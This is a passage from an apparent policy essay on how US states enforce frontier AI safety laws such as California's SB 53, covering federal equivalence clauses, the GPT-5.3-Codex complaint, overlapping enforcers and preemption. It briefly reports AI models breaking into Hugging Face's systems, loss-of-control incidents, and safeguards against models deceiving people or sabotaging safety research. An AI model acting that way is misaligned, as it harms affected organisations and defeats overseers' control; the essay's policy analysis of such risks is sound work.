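1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
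2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it will follow the federal document.
3. As long as it does, California treats it as complying with the state's incident reporting rules.
4. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates California law, and the attorney general can sue.

The fourth step could give states a strong role because federal guidance documents can count, even though they usually carry no penalty. CAISI, for example, is a federal agency with no power to punish anyone. If it published voluntary reporting standards that met the conditions, a state official would enforce them against a company that opted in through California, and the company could face a state penalty for ignoring them.

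California could lose information by accepting a federal rule, because it can accept one that does not require companies to send reports to the state. If developers reported only to CAISI, the attorney general could still sue over a missing report, but would have difficulty discovering that it was missing unless CAISI told the state.

Illinois has a similar but broader clause. A developer that uses it is treated as complying with the whole state law, but the federal document must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The Illinois agency "shall" designate federal documents that qualify, whereas Cal OES "may" do so.

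These clauses have little practical effect for now because no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as the Governor of California pointed out in September. They would become important if Congress passed one, but they do not guarantee that a state law would survive. KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether the option to follow federal rules would reduce the risk of preemption.

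SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A defense contract that forbids a company from disclosing certain information might therefore override some of the company's California reporting duties.

### What general consumer law adds

State laws against deceiving consumers generally let attorneys general demand documents, seek penalties and ask a court to order a company to change its practices. The settlement that 52 attorneys general reached with Meta in August 2026 showed how much pressure these powers can create, even though most of their states had no frontier AI law.

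Consumer law works best when a company has misled people, so prosecutors have little to use against catastrophic risk when a company says very little about safety. SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to publish their safety practices. If a company publishes a claim that it tests every model for a certain danger, an attorney general can compare that claim with what the company did.

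Consumer law may also let officials other than the attorney general act on violations of SB 53 in California. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as deceptive ones, and district attorneys and some city attorneys can enforce it. SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place. A district attorney could sue a developer by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that the legislature gave enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general alone. The district attorney has a reasonable argument, because the word "only" in SB 53 applies to the civil penalties in the section where it appears, but a court might not accept it.

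### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore state law. The group argued that a model in the high category needed special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

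OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

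An attorney general who took up the complaint could use two parts of SB 53. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI could cite the framework's ambiguity to claim that exception. The other requires the company to comply with its framework and has no good-faith exception, so the case would depend on what the framework meant. If the judge accepted OpenAI's interpretation, the state would have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, probably using OpenAI's test results and experts who could challenge them.

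This is a lot of work for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, and far less for OpenAI. The penalty section does not mention injunctions, so the attorney general would need another law to stop a release. Losing might still hurt OpenAI's reputation, and other companies would learn from a ruling how literally to take their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little beyond writing a plan and following it.

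The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Such silence is normal for prosecutors and keeps baseless complaints from harming companies, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether an investigation is slow or the office has decided to do nothing.

An SB 53 penalty would be easier to notice because it requires a lawsuit. New York and Illinois cannot have imposed penalties yet because their laws are not in force. Some supporters of California's SB 53 think its enforcement is too weak. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on two new California bills, describes one as SB 53 with "actual enforcement" added.

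### How many states could run a case?

Besides the three laws already passed, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. State laws can also cover companies based elsewhere. SB 315, for example, covers developers that merely deploy or operate a model partly within Illinois. But a state can more easily demand documents and interview witnesses when the company's offices are nearby, which gives California an advantage.

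A shortage of expert staff may constrain states more than a lack of legal authority. Checking OpenAI's claim about autonomy, for instance, would require people who understand model evaluations, and frontier developers pay those people very well. California has done the most to prepare. Bonta announced an AI oversight program in February 2026, and Cal OES has begun hiring specialists. One of those specialists helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment think tank on implementing SB 53. Another author has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI, so the state and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small pool of people.

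A year after SB 53 passed, California is the best-prepared state, but Ziosi and colleagues say it still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. They also think it needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

Illinois has a more reliable source of money because it charges large developers for the cost of administering its law. The emergency agency therefore does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for that part of its budget. Penalties go into a fund linked to the attorney general's office. This may help pay for future work, but it also gives the office some financial interest in winning cases. New York put its new AI office in a department that already supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners know how to inspect a powerful company's internal controls, though few will have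 tested an AI model.

For the next year or so, California is probably the only state that could investigate a frontier developer's technical claims largely by itself, and it would probably still need outside experts. New York and Illinois could more easily bring simple cases, such as those over a missing report or an unpublished framework. Other states could join a California-led case, or sue under consumer law when the deception was obvious.

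### A proposal to put evaluators inside the companies

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would strengthen SB 53 at several of these weak points. The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Companies would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.

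The bill would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a well-funded company with few customers could no longer avoid the strictest duties. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The lower threshold would cover more models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

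The main weakness of the Illinois audits is that a company can choose a lenient auditor. Having the state assign evaluators would prevent this. Evaluators based at the company could also see problems as they develop, instead of reconstructing them from documents a year later. But they might become too friendly with the company's staff, and they would need access to some of its most valuable secrets.

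The bill's most powerful new tool is the emergency order. Cal OES could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). This would let the state stop a dangerous model within days, which a lawsuit for a $1 million penalty could not do. But it would also give an office under the governor a power much like the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June, so published reasons and a quick hearing before a judge would matter here too.

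A second bill, SB 27, would go further by letting Cal OES limit how much computing power developers devote to frontier AI research. Bonta is sponsoring both bills, which suggests that the attorney general's office wants a larger role, though it may not have the staff for one. Legislators have just begun to consider the bills, and a federal law like the Great American AI Act could block parts of them before they take effect.

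## Do more enforcers make action more likely, and at what cost?

From January 2027, three attorneys general will be able to sue the same developer over the same concealed incident. Scholars of government have long disagreed about whether such overlap is worthwhile. Doran writes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that the dominant academic position is to minimize overlap. The classic defense of overlap is the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap."

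Landau starts with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate, landed safely, and said afterwards that the danger had been smaller than it seemed. Landau wanted government agencies to back each other up in the same way. He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a system with enough spare parts can be more reliable than any single part. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau argues that backups need not cost much, because reliability grows much faster than their number.

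State attorneys general do more than back up federal enforcers, however, because they can disagree with the federal government about what the law means. Lemos (2011), in *State Enforcement of Federal Law*, points out that a state empowered to enforce a federal statute can choose how strictly to enforce it and argue for its own interpretation. The state keeps that influence even where Congress has preempted state law. Congress has shared enforcement this way many times, and Andrews (2024), in *State Attorney General Enforcement of Federal Statutes*, compiled a collection of such laws for the Ohio attorney general's office.

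Bulman-Pozen (2012), in *Federalism as a safeguard of the separation of powers*, sees the states as a check on the president. Federal statutes are often vague, which lets the executive branch decide much of what they mean. When a state helps carry out the same statute and disagrees, both sides have to explain what Congress intended, and the state can turn to the courts or to Congress for support. This check works even when the parties are polarized, because state officials from the party opposing the president have a reason to object. But the argument applies only when there is a federal statute for states to help carry out. Until Congress passes one on AI safety, California can enforce its own law against OpenAI, but it cannot claim to be carrying out Congress's wishes when a federal agency refuses to act.

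### A simple model

Suppose a developer has broken a rule, and each of three enforcers has a 40% chance of acting on it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do nothing is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 78%. In general, if each of *n* enforcers independently has a chance *p* of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

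The same formula applies to mistaken enforcement. If each of three enforcers has a 5% chance of pursuing a developer that did nothing wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 14%.

Now suppose that 30% of the time, the evidence of a real violation never reaches any enforcer, perhaps because the developer hid it or one office kept the only report. The chance that at least one of three enforcers acts then falls from 78% to 55% (0.7 × 78%). Each additional enforcer raises that chance by less than the one before, and it can't exceed 70%.

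| Number of enforcers | Someone acts on a real violation | Someone acts, if all lack the evidence 30% of the time | Someone pursues an innocent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 55% | 14% |
| 5 | 92% | 65% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | just under 70% | 40% |

These figures are illustrative, because the frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to know the real rates. But they show that better evidence can increase enforcement more than extra enforcers can. If a new reporting rule cut the share of cases with missing evidence from 30% to 10%, three enforcers would act on 71% of real violations, while without the rule even an unlimited number of enforcers could act on at most 70%.

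The balance between good and bad cases also depends on how common violations are. Suppose 10 of 100 suspicious incidents are real violations. A single enforcer would act on 4 of the 10 and wrongly pursue 4 or 5 of the other 90. Three enforcers would act on about 8 real violations but also wrongly pursue about 13 innocent developers. The additional enforcers could still be worthwhile if one of the extra violations they caught might have led to a catastrophe and judges quickly dismissed the bad cases. They would not be worthwhile if the violations were late paperwork and each mistaken investigation delayed a useful model by months.

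### When enforcers fail together

Landau's argument works best when the backups fail for unrelated reasons. Doran notes that airliners can carry spare engines because each engine has its own risk of failing. Spare engines would help much less if they all drew fuel from one contaminated tank.

Attorneys general from the same party often act together. In early 2025, for example, thirteen attorneys general issued a joint statement objecting to a Justice Department memo on immigration enforcement (Legal Newsline's *Joint Statement From Thirteen State Attorneys General* (2025)). All thirteen were Democrats. If the 50 state attorneys general always acted as two party blocs, the model would have only two enforcers, and the chance of action would fall from almost 100% to 64%.

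The three states with frontier AI laws all have Democratic attorneys general, who have a political reason to act when federal officials under President Trump do not. If a Democratic president were close to the AI industry, they might be as reluctant to act as the federal agencies. Republican attorneys general would then have the motive to step in, but they have no frontier AI law to enforce. A similar law in one Republican-led state could therefore add more protection than one in another Democratic-led state.

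Enforcers may also wait for one another. Investigating a frontier developer's technical claims is expensive, so New York might hope that California will do it. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modeled agencies that choose how hard to work and found that several can achieve less than one. In the example above, action is less likely with three enforcers than with one if waiting cuts each office's chance of acting from 40% to less than about 16%. Ting also found that backups add less when even one agency already wants roughly what the lawmakers want. If California had an eager attorney general with plenty of experts, a second and third enforcer would be useful mainly in case the next attorney general was less eager.

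The most serious shared weakness in AI safety enforcement is probably the evidence, because officials under all three state laws depend heavily on developers to report their own incidents. California and Illinois also define a critical safety incident identically, which makes the laws easier for companies to follow but means that an event outside that definition can go unreported in both states.

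Security researchers call this a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every backup at once. It is one of three reasons the political scientist Scott Sagan gave for why adding guards can make a site less secure. The other two are that guards leave the work to others and that backups lead to overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the backups seem to make it safe. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas with a simulation, which supported two of the three, including common-mode errors. Overcompensation could happen in AI enforcement if, for example, a state legislature cut its attorney general's budget for technical staff because it trusted California to catch any problems.

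*Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (Clopton 2016) concludes that overlapping enforcers can catch more mistakes if they really differ from each other. The paper is about government agencies and private plaintiffs, but the same reasoning suggests that states should try to use different sources of evidence. One state might rely on company reports, while another pays its own testers or makes it easier for employees to come forward.

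### What the overlap costs

If three independent enforcers each have a 40% chance of acting on a violation, there is a 35% chance that at least two will act on it. In *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*, Dishman (2020) describes two problems that can follow. In "piling on," several enforcers each demand a penalty for the same conduct, and the total is more than the conduct deserves. In "piggybacking," enforcers join or copy a case after someone else has paid for the investigation.

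Dishman's main example is Deutsche Bank, which paid American and British authorities about $2.5 billion in 2015 for manipulating a benchmark interest rate. It then paid about $220 million to settle with 45 state attorneys general and $240 million to private plaintiffs, which raised the total by 18%. The case shows that a company can pay repeatedly for one scandal, but not that Deutsche Bank paid too much, because the first settlement might have been too small.

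Duplicate fines are a minor problem under the current frontier AI laws because the fines are low. A developer fined the maximum for a first violation in all three states would owe $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company these penalties cover. Consumer protection cases can cost far more, as Meta's settlement showed.

Uncertainty about who else might sue may matter more than the fines. Dishman points out that companies delay settling while they work this out. A developer might also tell one trusted agency about a near miss but keep quiet if it expected the report to bring lawsuits from several states. That would be a serious loss because so much disclosure is voluntary.

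Enforcers can also want different remedies. A federal agency may accept a smaller fine in return for better internal controls, and Dishman warns that a state demanding more money can endanger the deal. The conflict could be sharper with AI. Suppose the FTC let a developer keep a flawed model online under supervision because hospitals and banks were using it to find security holes. If a state then won a court order to shut the model down, the developer would have to obey, so the strictest enforcer would in effect decide for everyone.

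Publicity gives elected attorneys general another reason to bring cases against famous defendants. Dishman worries that they will favor quick settlements and headlines over less visible work. Federal agencies have this problem too. Dishman cites research finding that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued weak cases about backdated stock options while that scandal was in the news, which took attention away from more serious fraud. In AI, the extra attention would probably go to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A less famous developer with worse safeguards might face no more scrutiny than it would from a single enforcer.

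### Missouri's demands about chatbot answers

In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' opinions of presidents. An advocacy group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism, and some put Donald Trump last. Bailey called this "censorship targeted at our President" in his office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*.

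The letters relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer law against deceptive business practices. Bailey argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral while training them to be biased. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) asked for all documents about the training data, weighting and design that had led its chatbot, Copilot, to rank Trump unfavorably. He also suggested that Microsoft might lose the immunity that federal law gives to neutral publishers.

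This was a weak consumer protection case. A company can deceive customers about how it trains a chatbot, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which a court would struggle to call false. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the chatbots had also given reasons, citing the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and that Bailey wanted Trump to get credit for the Abraham Accords, a set of agreements between Israel and Arab states.

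Bailey's office contradicted itself about which chatbots had ranked Trump last. Its letter to Microsoft said that three of the six had done so, including Copilot, but its press release listed the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

Critics saw the letters as political pressure. The libertarian magazine Reason accused Bailey of harassing the companies. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasted the letters with subpoenas from Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman investigating whether the Biden administration had pressed companies to censor their AI products. In Platformer's view, Bailey was complaining that the companies did not censor their chatbots enough when the subject was Trump.

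The usual checks had little chance to work. Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance," so there was no order for a judge to review, as when the federal government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Other states could not withdraw the letters, and federal officials had little reason to object to a complaint made on the president's behalf. In August 2025, the Trump administration chose Bailey as co-deputy director of the FBI. That doesn't show that the letters helped him get the job, but an attorney general who doesn't owe his current job to the president may still hope the president will appoint him to his next one.

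Bailey's action in Missouri is a good example of how one of 50 attorneys general can misuse a broad law. He used a general ban on deception, so repealing the frontier AI laws would not have prevented it. Among the frontier rules, reporting deadlines leave the least room for such misuse. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk leaves somewhat more, and the proposed power to suspend a model would leave far more.

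Bailey's letters also did little immediate harm compared with what a federal official can do. They did not take any product off the market, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did. But most companies sell the same chatbot throughout the country, so if a company had quietly changed its chatbot's answers to satisfy Missouri, users in the other 49 states would have received them too.

### How to limit the costs

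Rose, in *State Enforcement of National Policy*, accepts the warnings about waste and distorted policy, but also accepts the argument that states can make up for a federal agency that has grown too close to the industry it regulates. Giving one office all the power would prevent duplicate cases, but Dishman notes that companies may find a single enforcer easier to influence, and therefore prefers partnerships between enforcers.

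In a joint investigation, states can split the cost of experts and question a company's engineers once instead of separately. But the other states may simply trust the state leading the investigation. If California led and wrongly concluded that a developer had followed its safety framework, 20 partner states might accept that conclusion without checking it. They could avoid this by sharing the documents and test results but deciding separately whether to sue. States that only sign the final settlement add little independent judgment.

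Congress can also require states to warn a federal agency before they sue. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a state to notify the FTC first, and it lets the FTC join the case. The notice gives federal officials a chance to explain that a suit would expose a secret investigation or interfere with a repair already under way. But the act also bars a state from suing a company for violating a rule while the FTC has a case pending against that company under the same rule. Under a similar AI law, a federal agency could protect a friendly developer by filing a weak case first and pursuing it slowly. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring notice but letting states sue while a federal case is pending.

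To avoid duplicate penalties, Clopton suggests deducting what a company has already paid from any later penalty for the same violation. Suppose a violation deserves a total penalty of $10 million. If a federal agency collects $6 million, a state can seek only the remaining $4 million. If the agency settles for a token $100,000, the state can still seek $9.9 million. A rule that let the first settlement cancel every other claim would also prevent double payment, but it would let the most lenient office settle the matter for everyone.

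These measures would not have helped much against the Missouri letters, which involved one state, no lawsuit and no penalty. A company that receives such a letter can ignore a voluntary request, or ask a federal court to block an investigation that punishes it for protected speech. Either choice risks a public fight with an elected official, so the company may find it easier to change its chatbot's answer.

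## What is the case for one national standard and one enforcer?

Missouri's letters relied on a general consumer law, and even the Trump administration wants states to keep enforcing such laws. But it objects to states regulating how companies develop AI. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications" and recommended that Congress set a single "minimally burdensome" standard.

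Others want a national standard too. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act and in July introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it. OpenAI has published its own plan for a federal law. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the country needs federal expertise. These advocates disagree about how much state law a national standard should replace.

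### The cost of differing state rules

In February 2025, Obernolte called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue." He warned that without national rules the country would get a "patchwork" of competing state laws, as it had on data privacy (Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws*, 2025). A company selling one model nationwide might then need different documents, or even different model versions, for different states. By March 2026, David Sacks was telling reporters about "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" (Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*).

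Most state AI bills fail, so the number introduced can exaggerate the urgency of a national standard. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) had counted 1,561 for 2026 by March. States enacted 144 bills in 2025, many of which had little effect on AI companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) looked only at bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210, of which about 20 had passed.

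Only three states have enacted frontier safety laws. Connecticut copied one part of those laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

The three laws also match closely. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck (2026) compared the California and New York laws clause by clause and found the same computing threshold, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same topics for safety frameworks. In the framework section, a developer must say how it "approaches" each topic in California and how it "handles" each one in New York. Bullock considers the transparency provisions of all three laws substantially identical. Where the reporting deadlines differ, a developer can satisfy every state by meeting the shortest one. No state requires what another forbids, although a developer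 still has to deal with three sets of officials and, in Illinois, an annual audit.

Knapp (2026) concludes in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that the states are more likely to create a de facto national standard than a 50-state patchwork. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal safety laws, but the texts of the three laws support his conclusion.

Nobody appears to have measured what these new laws cost companies. The closest official estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take up to 15 AI companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Industry groups called that estimate far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company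 per year.

If each of the three state laws cost the higher amount, with no savings from overlapping work, the total would be about $2.4 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. This is only a rough guide. Rinehart warns that such estimates are often badly wrong, and when he asked three chatbots about the Commerce rule, their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The much larger totals that also circulate usually concern broader laws, such as California privacy rules that could cover more than 50,000 businesses.

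Safety work may cost far more than paperwork, especially if it delays a release. But a national standard saves money only where state rules differ or duplicate each other. If Congress required the same tests as California, developers would still pay for them.

The patchwork argument is therefore stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law. New York's new AI office can write its own rules, which could make the state's law differ more from California's. If California put evaluators inside companies, as AB 1 proposes, and New York sent different ones, a developer could face two teams seeking access to the same secrets.

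State laws already vary more on chatbots than on frontier safety, where the states have so far mostly agreed. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, with Republican-backed bills more likely to include strict age checks. Yet President Trump's December 2025 order listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. The administration is thus more willing to accept differing rules on chatbots than on frontier safety.

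### One large state deciding for everyone

One state's law can affect the whole country even if no other state passes a conflicting one. If California made a company remove a capability from its model, a hospital in Texas would probably lose it too, and Texans cannot vote out the California legislators responsible. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in 2025, the policy analyst Adam Thierer urged Congress to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond state borders.

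How serious this is depends on what the state requires. California's current law mostly requires companies to publish information and follow their own safety plans, so Texans get the information without having to accept California's view of how safe a model should be. The proposed SB 27, by contrast, could slow progress for customers in all 50 states if it limited the computing power that developers could devote to frontier research.

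Texans are also exposed to the risks of a model trained in California if California does nothing. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) similarly argues that people's protection should not depend on their zip code. That is a good reason for a federal floor, which would protect Texans while letting California go further. Only a federal ceiling would also protect Texans from California's choices, by stopping Californians from choosing stricter rules for companies based in their own state.

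### Information that states cannot see

OpenAI's plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), lists what the federal government can offer: classified intelligence, experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, secure computers, and links with foreign governments. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, adds that states should not be "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country."

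Some safety tests may require classified information, which is a serious argument for federal testing. Suppose a model gives detailed advice about growing a dangerous virus. To judge whether the advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester may need to know which step past weapons programs failed at. A state employee without a security clearance cannot look that up, and the federal government has good reason not to share it with all 50 states.

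But many violations involve no secrets. A state attorney general needs no knowledge of weapons to prove that a company filed a report late, never published its framework or failed to hire an auditor. A state would have more trouble proving that a developer lied about a model's abilities if the only proof were a classified test. Even then, a federal agency might be able to share its conclusion without revealing the test.

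Secrecy also makes a single federal decision-maker harder to check, as Commerce's action against Anthropic in June showed. OpenAI itself warns against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper" and wants outside experts to test models too. Its plan would require the most capable models to go through CAISI testing before release. This would give federal experts the best information, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran late.

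### Bullock's argument for federal capacity

Bullock's case for federal involvement rests on how long it takes to build a competent regulator. It has five steps:

1. Within ten years, and possibly within two, AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security.
2. If so, the government may have to intervene heavily.
3. The federal government would almost certainly have to do this work, because it has far more staff, money and expertise than any state, and because the Constitution and practical necessity leave major national security projects to it.
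4. An agency cannot learn to do such work well in a few days or months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building expertise now.

He uses the Illinois audit requirement as an example of what states cannot do. The statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence," but neither phrase specifies what an auditor of a frontier developer must test, or how well. Illinois officials cannot easily fill in the details because the law gives them no explicit power to write rules for audits.

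The developers also pay the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by causing them as little trouble as possible. Eventually, the main thing discouraging a company from hiring a lenient auditor would be the chance of a lawsuit after something goes wrong. He thinks Illinois designed its provisions well but lacks the capacity to run a complex program for technology companies based elsewhere.

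Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors, revoke licenses, write conflict-of-interest rules and set minimum requirements for audits. Companies would still pay them, but an auditor who approved everything could lose its license. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock says xAI currently satisfies California's law with a brief, general description of its safety practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

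This is the most convincing of the four arguments, but much of the federal capacity does not exist yet. In a separate essay, Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The draft bill would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have to provide the money. The White House framework opposes any new federal body to write AI rules and recommends relying on existing agencies and industry standards. Supporters of preemption who accept that advice cannot also count on CAISI becoming the regulator Bullock describes.

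OpenAI's plan has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the plan for describing preemption in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and auditing bodies that would make the federal system work. If Congress preempted state laws before setting these up, the laws could disappear years before a capable federal system replaced them.

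Illinois could fix part of its problem by giving an agency the power to write audit rules. Finding people who could write good rules is harder, but the state could copy federal standards if CAISI published them. States would benefit from a stronger CAISI even if they kept their own laws.

Bullock doesn't think his argument justifies giving up state law. He thinks the draft bill would do more harm than good as written, because it would block too many state laws, including stricter ones that states might pass as the risks grow. He also doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make AI safety a priority, though he thinks a good statute could still be useful later, when officials might care more.

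The Institute for Law and AI, where Bullock works, offers airline law as a model for narrower preemption. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services," but left most other state aviation law alone. Congress had decades of experience with air travel by then but has much less with frontier AI, so it is more likely to block a state law that later turns out to be useful.

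### Reverse federalism and OpenAI's request to California

Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism," a few large states pass matching safety laws, which together work as a national standard until Congress turns them into federal law. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, so states could no longer revise the rules they first wrote.

Thierer worries about large states making national policy, while OpenAI's strategy depends on it. Nathan Calvin, who followed the company's lobbying on SB 53, found the term "reverse federalism" unnecessary. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. States have often tried out policies that Congress later adopted, but it is less common for one company to coordinate the process. Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook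 with reverse federalism strategy* describes the campaign as an attempt to get favorable rules in as many states as possible.

OpenAI used to be much less keen on state regulation. It opposed California's first frontier safety bill in 2024. In August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with CAISI, so under this proposal California's rules might have required almost nothing new of it. The company did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

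On August 21, 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. California's legislative session was almost over, and AB 1, which would make the law cover such incidents, was not introduced until December.

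The request is hard to reconcile with Lehane's July warning that states should not carry out "highly technical reviews." To enforce a monitoring duty, California would have to judge whether a developer's systems could detect a model breaking out of a test. It might rely on auditors, but officials would still need to know whether the auditors had done a good job.

Some people suspect that OpenAI wants stricter rules because its competitors would struggle to afford them. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, said that the proposed requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He added that the protections might still be needed. OpenAI acknowledged the cost problem in Lehane's 2025 letter, which asked California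 to exempt small developers from requirements that larger companies were "in a better position to bear."

OpenAI could also have a less cynical commercial motive. It says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If the law made Google and xAI take similar measures, OpenAI would no longer be at a disadvantage for being careful. The effect on start-ups would depend mostly on the law's thresholds. SB 53's revenue threshold spares most small firms its heaviest duties, but legislators could apply a new monitoring duty more widely. A federal law with the same thresholds would give OpenAI the same protection from smaller competitors, so suspicion of OpenAI's motives is a reason to examine its proposals closely at either level of government.

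### One rule, fifty-one enforcers

A national rule can have more than one enforcer. In their June article, Obernolte and Trahan said that state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the federal standard and take enforcement action. If all 50 states opted in, they and one federal agency could enforce the same rule.

The four arguments for centralization give much more support to a national rule than to a single enforcer.

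| Argument | Does it support one national rule? | Does it support a single enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Differing rules are costly | Yes, increasingly so if state laws diverge | Only if enforcers interpret the same rule differently |
| One large state can decide for everyone | Yes, if the rule is a ceiling | Mainly for orders that take a model off the market |
| States lack classified information | Yes, for testing standards | For cases that depend on secret evidence |
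| Federal agencies have more capacity | Yes, for technical rules such as audit standards | Not much, if states can use those rules in court |

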